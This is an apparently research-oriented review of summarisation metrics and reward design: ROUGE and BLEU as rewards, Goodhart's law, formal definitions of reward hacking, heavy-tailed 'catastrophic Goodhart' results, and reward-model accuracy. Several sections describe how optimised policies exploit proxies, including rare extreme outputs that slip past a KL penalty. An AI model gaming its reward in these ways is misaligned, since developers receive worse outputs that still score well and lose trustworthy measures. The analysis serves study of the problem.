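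Someone choosing between finished systems needs a metric that agrees with people at the system level. Training on ROUGE relies instead on comparisons within a document. An oracle search compares selections from one article, and self-critical reinforcement learning compares two summaries of the same article.

### ROUGE on single summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, argued that ROUGE misleads reinforcement learning for this reason. Earlier studies had found that ROUGE ranks systems well, so the team tested it on individual summaries. They used 2,500 ratings from an existing collection of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the journalist's highlights and four machine-written summaries. Each rating averaged the scores of five crowd workers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

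They called a summary good if its rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Then they checked how well each metric picked out the good ones.

| Metric | Rank correlation with ratings | Picks that were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% | 43% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors | 0.31 | 44% | 48% |
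| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

Fewer than half of ROUGE's picks were good. Apart from ties, at most two summaries in five can be good by this definition, so random picks would be good at most 40% of the time, and perhaps much less often.

The learned reward in the last row is a small network on top of BERT. It takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary, and learns from pairs of summaries using the same kind of loss as Stiennon and colleagues' later reward model. Böhm's team tested it on articles held out from training.

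They then used the learned reward to train summarizers. In the cleaner of their two comparisons, they took an existing system that extracts sentences and rewrites them, and replaced the ROUGE-based reward for the extraction step with the learned one. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3. Raters scored the new system's summary higher on 75% of the articles and lower on 15%. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered 20 articles, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant. A length cap kept the new summaries about as long as the old ones, so length is unlikely to explain the result. Reduced repetition may explain some of it, since six of the old summaries had redundant sentences and only two of the new ones did.

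In the other comparison, five people rated extracts from 30 articles. Böhm's system, trained on the learned reward, averaged 2.52, and Refresh averaged 2.27. The extraction step of the system above had the highest ROUGE of the three but averaged 1.66. These systems differ in much more than their rewards, and Böhm's also got a bonus for choosing opening sentences.

Low summary-level agreement doesn't by itself ruin training. Random errors can average out over many articles, as with near-ties in oracle labels, but recurring errors, such as the credit ROUGE gives to fragments, do lasting harm.

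### How large a difference in ROUGE matters

System-level agreement is also weaker than it looks. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured it with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of system pairs that the metric and people rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. The paper used two sets of ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25.

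| Pairs of systems compared | τ on SummEval | τ on REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE ranks about 54% of pairs of systems correctly, barely better than chance. Most of its agreement with human rankings comes from easy pairs, in which the systems score several points apart. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that the average improvement reported on CNN/DailyMail was only 0.5 ROUGE-1. Most gains from new labels or reinforcement learning in extractive systems were no larger, so they are weak evidence that readers would prefer the new summaries.

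The estimates for close pairs are rough. On SummEval they rest on about 24 pairs, and the human rankings would change somewhat with a different sample of articles. Deutsch and colleagues think a long run of small ROUGE gains probably reflects progress, even if many of them are not real.

Metrics disagree with people partly because people disagree with each other about what belongs in a summary, and a single score can't match all of them. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, of which an average of only 0.6 were marked by three or more people. This rose to 1.4 when the summary had to answer three given questions.

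Human ratings can also vary too little for a metric to correlate well with them. *CHI* (2026) points out that 81.6% of SummEval's summaries have the maximum rating for factual consistency, which makes it hard for any metric to achieve a high summary-level correlation.

### Summaries that readers preferred despite low scores

Even large differences in ROUGE no longer seemed safe to trust once researchers compared systems that had learned to summarize in different ways. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) tested three such systems. BRIO learned from the reference summaries of one dataset at a time. T0 learned many tasks, including summarization on these datasets. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, received only an instruction to summarize the article in a given number of sentences.

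For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, readers saw all three summaries and chose the best, with ties allowed. The ROUGE scores come from older test articles, 500 from each dataset, with XSum as the BBC dataset.

| System | Best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

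On the BBC articles, readers ranked the systems in exactly the reverse order of their ROUGE scores, even though BRIO led GPT-3 by 20 ROUGE points. Readers often rejected BRIO's summaries there for containing misleading or wrong information. Preferences varied, and all three readers of an article agreed on GPT-3 less than 30% of the time.

Systems score higher on ROUGE when they have learned a dataset's style. T0 outscored GPT-3 on three of the four datasets that Goyal and colleagues tested, all except Newsroom, the only one missing from T0's training. In earlier comparisons, most systems had been trained to imitate the same reference summaries, so a higher score could reflect greater skill at a shared task. GPT-3 had not been trained on that task, so its scores are harder to compare with theirs.

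However, a low score for a language model is sometimes correct. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people compared human-written summaries with those of five language models on five datasets. They preferred the human ones, which were more informative and more faithful to the source. Similarity to a reference is a better sign of quality when the reference is a good summary, and the CNN/DailyMail highlights often are not good summaries.

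Recent tests mostly find that ROUGE agrees poorly with human judgements. *References Matter* found little or no correlation on individual summaries, and the correlation was weaker for summaries by language models than for those by older systems. Adding reference summaries improved the correlation on SummEval. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports weak or negative correlations for ROUGE and BLEU on most of its datasets, but a substantial one for ROUGE-1 on patents, where exact terminology matters.

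### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate summaries instead. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites evidence that these judges agree with people better than older metrics do, though the correlations are still low to moderate and vary widely between methods. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that no single model was the best judge of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness alike.

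Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested several models on a narrower task, judging whether the source article supports a summary. On 7,793 examples, the best one reached a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements, while an older model trained on ratings from the same collection reached 0.59. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, although human raters agree only 73% of the time. The two models seem to share some errors, so a second judge of the same kind may add little.

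Judges also have biases that depend on the text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on pairs of human and machine summaries. Their bias varied with how much the two summaries overlapped, and they struggled even when the overlap was limited. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, by contrast, the judges, like people, rated human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence and conciseness, they rated several models' summaries as highly as the human ones, or slightly higher.

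### Goodhart's law

Even a high correlation with human judgement describes only the outputs people rated. Optimisation changes the outputs, and the correlation may not hold for the new ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance on summaries from their best model.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

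*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a metric can weaken its agreement with what it is meant to measure. The examples here apply those categories to summarisation.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The highest-scoring of several good summaries happens to use the journalist's wording |
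| Extremal | The highest scores belong to outputs unlike those used to validate the metric | A summary breaks into fragments, but people had checked the metric only on whole sentences |
| Causal | Someone raises the score without improving what normally produces a high score | A program adds the names in the story to every summary, because good summaries tend to mention them |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the metric | An entrant in a contest ranked by ROUGE recall submits whole articles |

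These kinds often occur together. The causal kind arises only through intervention. Choosing an existing summary because it mentions the right names may well be sensible, but adding names to a bad summary doesn't make it good.

### The simplest case

Regressional Goodhart needs only a goal and some noise. Let the metric be M = Q + N, where Q is quality and N is a normally distributed error unrelated to Q. Both have an average of 0, Q is also normal, and their variances are 1 and 3. The variance of M is then 4, and its correlation with quality is

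1 / √(1 × 4) = 0.5

The expected quality of an output with metric score m is

E[ Q | M = m ] = m × 1/4

An output that scores 4 units above average on the metric is therefore expected to be 1 unit above average in quality, with the other 3 units due to error.

In this model, selecting by the metric always helps somewhat. With best-of-n sampling, the expected quality of the chosen output keeps rising with n, at half the rate it would if outputs were selected by quality itself. The model can explain why a large gain on the metric brings a disappointing gain in quality, but not why quality would fall. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for the shortfall by dividing the metric's gain by four.

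A decline requires something else, such as outputs that score highly because of a feature that makes them worse. Suppose one output in a thousand is garbled, with a metric score of 10 and a quality of −3, and all the others follow the model above. The table gives the expected quality of the output with the highest metric score.

| Outputs to choose from | Normal errors only | With rare garbled outputs |
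|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | −1.30 |

The garbled outputs lower the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a human evaluation of 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of including none of them. Yet the highest-scoring output of 1,000 is garbled 63% of the time, and its expected quality is well below that of a random output. Strong selection can therefore raise quality with one metric and lower it with another that has nearly the same correlation.

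*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply, with little warning, once optimisation leaves the range that people have checked. The metric's score doesn't show the change because it keeps rising.

### Heavy-tailed errors

When quality and error are unrelated, very strong selection can also be useless if huge errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

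Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again let the metric be the sum of quality and independent error. They proved that if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of outputs above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores are almost always due to extremely large errors. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

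*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. The heavy-tailed result is an instance of the weak form.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty, like the one Stiennon's team used to keep the policy close to its starting point, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the starting model produces an output with a reward of about t or more with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Raising that probability to 1/t adds about 1 to the average reward, at a KL cost of roughly

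(1/t) × log( (1/t) / (1/t³) )

The penalty is 0.09 for t = 100 and only 0.002 for t = 10,000. A policy can therefore gain reward with almost no penalty by very rarely producing outputs with extremely high scores, while its average quality barely changes. If the original probability is e^(−t), a light tail, the penalty stays close to 1 at both values of t. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them.

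Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would maximise the larger model's score. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This makes the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those models, but the reassuring theorems about light-tailed error also assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

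ROUGE never exceeds 1, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. A failure of independence better explains the fragments in Paulus and colleagues' summaries, because the fragments raised the score and made the text worse, as the garbled outputs do in the example.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is certain to be safe. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

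J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy ranks one policy higher while the true reward ranks the other higher. They illustrate this with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

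These policies are fixed choices of rooms. If the policies can be random, as a language model's are, Skalse and colleagues prove that no useful proxy is unhackable. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and the trivial case in which one of the rewards is constant. Ranking every individual output correctly is not enough, as three possible summaries of an article show:

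| Summary | Quality | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The metric ranks the summaries correctly. But a policy that always writes B has an average quality of 1 and an average metric score of 2, while one that writes A or C with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. The first policy gets the higher metric score, though the second writes better summaries on average.

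The definition is very strict. A metric is hackable if switching from any one policy to another would raise its score but lower quality, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to make that switch. Almost every metric is therefore hackable, and hackability doesn't predict whether a particular summarizer will get worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation. For finite sets of policies, they prove that some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions always exists.

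*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers do. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse's definition. For a summariser, the natural base policy is the supervised network that reinforcement learning starts from. If readers' ratings represent the true reward, Paulus and colleagues' network trained with the mixed loss was not reward hacking, but their network trained only on ROUGE-L was, because readers rated it below the supervised network.

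## Which rewards produce better language models

Paulus and colleagues got their broken summaries by training a small recurrent network on ROUGE-L. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran similar experiments on large language models, and most kept the training method fixed while changing the reward. Rewarding word overlap worked nearly as well as using a reward model with billions of parameters in some experiments, but in others it left the language model no better or made it worse. The results of training with learned reward models were also hard to predict, and the most accurate reward models did not always produce the best policies.

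### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of the experiments on word overlap use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at the company DeepSeek developed for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, usually four or eight. GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of each answer into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

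Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It limits the size of each update and usually includes a KL penalty. The group's mean serves the same purpose as the self-critical baseline in earlier systems.

If four answers have rewards of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 10, 12, 14 and 16 would give the same advantages, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter within a group.

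### BLEU as a reward

BLEU, the translation metric, counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference and penalizes answers shorter than the reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first checked how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer people prefer. It used about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read two answers to their own request and pick the better one. Such requests come without reference answers, so language models wrote the references.

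| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

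The paper also gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. With 900 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references may be as good as either reward model.

ROUGE agreed with labellers much less often in Stiennon and colleagues' tests. Those comparisons were probably harder, since both summaries came from the same model and choosing the longer one also worked less well.

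The references had to be good and of a suitable length. Gemini is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched words in a long reference obscure the differences between two answers. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where people can write a correct answer in many ways.

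They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, they selected the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the reference answers in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in which GPT-4.1-mini judges answers to user requests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
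|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own finished version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, with results that were either better than those from the reward model or within 2.4 points of them. Random rewards did not have this effect, so the gains didn't come from GRPO alone.

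The supervised training results make BLEU's success less surprising. With as many training steps as GRPO, supervised training on the same references beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and nearly tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair, but much of BLEU's success here may be due to references that were good enough to imitate directly.

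Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which reward had produced each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties as favourable to the BLEU-trained model, so the second annotator found the other model's answer strictly better in 47.5% of pairs. The two annotators agreed only moderately. The comparison rules out a collapse like the one in Paulus's summaries, but it is too small to establish that the models are equally good.

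An automatic fact-checking tool also scored the BLEU-trained model slightly higher than the one trained with a reward model on two sets of questions (89.0 against 87.0 and 54.2 against 50.5), and nearly the same on a third.

After training with BLEU, the 7B model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model 52%. The word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so BLEU could hardly have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had, since the models trained with a reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. They removed these openings before the human comparison so that annotators couldn't use them to tell the models apart.

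### How much the prompts and references mattered

Chang and colleagues also trained the 7B model on sets of 1,000 prompts, varying the prompts, the references or the reward. The starting model scored 34.3.

| Prompts | References | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | Standard | BLEU | 45.3 |
| Random | Standard | BLEU | 40.7 |
| Easiest | Standard | BLEU | 33.4 |
| Hardest | o4-mini | BLEU | 42.9 |
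| Hardest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | BLEU | 34.6 |
| Hardest | Five per prompt | BLEU | 44.2 |
| Hardest | Five per prompt | BERTScore | 44.2 |
| Hardest | Five per prompt | BLEU and ROUGE-L | 41.6 |
| Hardest | None | 8B reward model | 44.1 |

Changing the metric while keeping the same five references changed the score by at most 2.6 points, compared with more than 10 points for changing the prompts or the writer of the references. The paper states that BLEU training improved the model at every level of difficulty, but with the easiest prompts the model scored slightly lower than it did before training.

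Training with Gemini's references produced almost no gain, though they had agreed with users 69.5% of the time. Length may again be the reason. Gemini's answers to the training prompts averaged about 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), but training capped the model's answers at 512. The model therefore could not match the length of a typical Gemini answer, and BLEU penalized it for being too short.

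Across the five models that wrote single references, agreement with users correlated at only 0.34 with the trained policy's score. With five points, this is hardly evidence of any relation, though Chang and colleagues call it moderately strong.

### Training towards worse answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, had much less success with overlap as a reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to answer open-ended questions, and compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, and their own PrefBERT. PrefBERT is a network with 150 million parameters that reads the reference and the answer and predicts a quality rating. They had trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.

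GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and so did four of the authors, who covered 150 prompts without knowing which model had written what. These are the results for the 3B model:

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Supervised, on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
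| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the 3B model slightly lower after training on ROUGE-L. The 1.5B model's rating fell more, from 3.21 to 2.62. The human raters scored the ROUGE-trained 3B model 0.10 higher than the starting model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

People disagreed with GPT-4 much more about the policy trained with the reward model. By step 60 of training, its answers were reaching the maximum length. GPT-4 rated these answers highest of all the trained models, while people found them tiresome and ranked only the supervised model lower. The human rating for PrefBERT is less certain because the overall figure of 3.36 is below the figure for each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of the figures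 must be wrong.

The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to learn from. But that is 5 points on the usual 100-point scale, a larger gain than Paulus and colleagues achieved with the same metric. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so small differences still produce full-sized advantages. The problem may instead be that small ROUGE-L differences between long answers are a poor guide to which answer is better, and rescaling magnifies them.

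The supervised row suggests another reason. Many of the references were casual Reddit answers, and imitating them lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's answers by a full point. On the Reddit questions alone, the rating fell from 3.90 to 2.19. The model's own answers were already better than the references, so a reward for resembling the references trained it toward worse answers. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, imitation improved the models. A developer who plans to train on word overlap could therefore run supervised training on the references first, as a quick test.

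Poor references can't be the whole explanation, because PrefBERT used the same ones and still raised GPT-4's rating of the model's answers. Unlike ROUGE-L, PrefBERT could give a high score to an answer worded differently from the reference, because it had learned from rated answers.

Chang's team started with models that had little or no training in following instructions and chose the prompts those models handled worst, while Li's team started with finished models and did not select hard prompts. On Chang's benchmarks, the developers' finished versions scored higher than any of the BLEU-trained versions, so Li's models may have had little left to gain from training on an overlap metric. Because the two studies differ in references, prompts, starting models and metrics, they can't show how much each difference contributed.

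### Raising one metric at the expense of others

Overlap with a reference answer should be a safer reward when there are fewer acceptable answers, as in translation or questions about a short passage. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward to train IBM's Granite Speech models, which take speech as input and write text. On questions about audiobook passages, GRPO raised the 2B model's BLEU from 27.7 to 44.9, while supervised training raised it to 40.9. On English-to-German speech translation, GRPO raised the 8B model's BLEU from 32.5 to 35.1, while supervised training lowered it to 31.6.

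They then trained the 2B model on the audiobook questions with five rewards. The last, METEOR, is another word-matching metric, but it also counts related forms of a word as matches.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 40.9 | 65.1 | 49.1 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.9 | 68.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
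| GRPO, ROUGE-2 | 37.8 | 68.6 | 54.2 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 38.0 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| GRPO, METEOR | 37.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own metric. The three models trained on ROUGE scored less than one point higher on ROUGE than the BLEU-trained model, but six or seven points lower on BLEU. They also scored below the supervised model on BLEU and METEOR, which ROUGE scores alone would not have shown.

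BLEU was the best all-round reward in Elmakies and colleagues' experiment, with the highest average over six metrics, including BLEU itself and BERTScore. It still comes first if its own scores are left out. However, they used no human judges, and a language model wrote the reference answers to the audiobook questions. For this task, the experiment shows little gap between the training target and system performance when a policy trains directly on the metric, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

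### Combining imperfect factuality metrics

If each metric has its own flaws, training on several at once might help, because a summary that exploits one metric's flaws may still score poorly on another. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tries this with two measures of whether a summary agrees with its source, both of which need little compute. SBERTScore compares numerical representations of sentences, and SummaC estimates whether the source logically implies the summary.

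The model writes two similar summaries of each document, for instance the two most probable ones in a beam search. Ye's team keep the pair only if both metrics score the same summary higher, which discards between 27% and 37% of the pairs. They then train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-scoring summary relative to the other and needs no separate reward model. Because only the ranking within each pair is used, the two metrics don't have to be put on a common scale.

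Early experiments used the scores directly as rewards. The model often lost abilities it already had unless both it and the metric were large.

The table gives AlignScore results for BBC articles. AlignScore is a third factuality metric, not used in training. All the pairs came from beam search.

| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both | Both, with disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
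| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Using a single metric lowered the score in three of the eight cases, while using both always raised it. Removing the disagreements usually helped further, though not for GPT-J. The gains were large for the older models and small for the newer ones, which started with much higher scores. AlignScore works similarly to SummaC, so the two may share some errors, and part of the gain could come from exploiting them. Scores on FactCC, a less similar metric, also improved.

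Training made the summaries more factually consistent but lowered ROUGE-L for every model, in BART's case from 36.4 to 33.9. ChatGPT also compared the overall quality of 500 pairs of summaries for each model and dataset. The new summaries beat those from before training in only one of eight comparisons, with a win rate as low as 39%. Summaries from models trained on human preferences beat the new summaries in all three available comparisons.

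Ye and colleagues found that the summaries ChatGPT preferred contained more detail, while their own summaries left out details that might be wrong. Omitting details is an easy way to avoid errors. Some readers would accept this loss of detail, but neither factuality metric measures how much useful information a summary has lost.

### Accuracy as a proxy for a good reward model

Learned reward models and evaluation metrics serve much the same purpose. Gehrmann argues that the two research fields are repeating each other's work, and found that citations between them make up less than 10% of the total.

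Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks two answers in the right order. Accuracy is itself a proxy for how good a policy the reward model produces in training. Measuring that directly takes a lot of compute because it requires training a policy with each reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well reward models work as a proxy, using 1,865 prompts that cover factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, a reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

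Benchmark scores were a good predictor of how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers per prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven other tasks.

The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik's team used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network to estimate the baseline. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version that its developers had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

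Some reward models with even higher scores produced worse policies. Policies were significantly weaker when the reward model came from a different line of models, and also when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The difference in model line had the larger effect, which persisted when Malik's team changed the strength of the KL penalty. It occurred even between closely related models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model, yet reward models built on the first worked poorly for training the second.

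Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the same line as their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model. Their results come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they may understate the differences between reward models. If a reward model made its policy worse late in training, the results would still show only the earlier peak.

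### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards, because it keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can make training slow even when the reward model is accurate.

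Suppose a policy can give only two answers, with rewards r₁ and r₂. It gives the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the two answers' logits, the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. The average reward is

J = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

and its gradient is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The variance of the reward under this policy is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)². If it is close to zero, so is the gradient, and training hardly changes the policy. In all three of these cases the reward model is perfectly accurate, because it ranks the better answer first:

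| p | r₁ | r₂ | Variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the second case, the rewards are almost equal. In the third, they are far apart, but the policy almost never produces the better answer.

When there are more possible answers, a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster than a more accurate one. Suppose a policy starts with four equally likely answers and has a separate logit for each.

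| Answer | True quality | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| D | 1 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

The first reward model ranks all six pairs of answers correctly. The second ranks only three correctly, the ones that include D, the best answer. Yet at the start of training, the policy's true quality rises 25 times as fast with the second model, because that model scores D clearly above the rest.

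Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. Let V be the average variance of the reward under the starting policy. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training, and accuracy doesn't appear in it. It works in only one direction, since low variance guarantees slow learning but high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from samples.

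### Can one rescale the rewards?

One objection is that a developer could multiply the rewards. In the example with four answers, multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 25 would remove its initial disadvantage.

Razin and colleagues reply that estimates of a very small gradient may be mostly noise, and rescaling would amplify that noise too. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends they found. They also put all rewards on a common scale before comparing variances, so that a reward model can't have a high variance just because its scores are on a larger scale.

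Their reply is stronger when the rewards differ slightly but reliably, as in the second row of the two-answer table, because the sampling noise shrinks along with the gradient and multiplying restores both. It is weaker in the third row, where the better answer has a probability of 0.001, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would include it. In all the other groups the rewards are identical, so multiplying their difference still gives zero.

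Scaling up the rewards weakens any KL penalty relative to them, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. If the small differences between rewards are mostly reward model errors, scaling also amplifies those errors.

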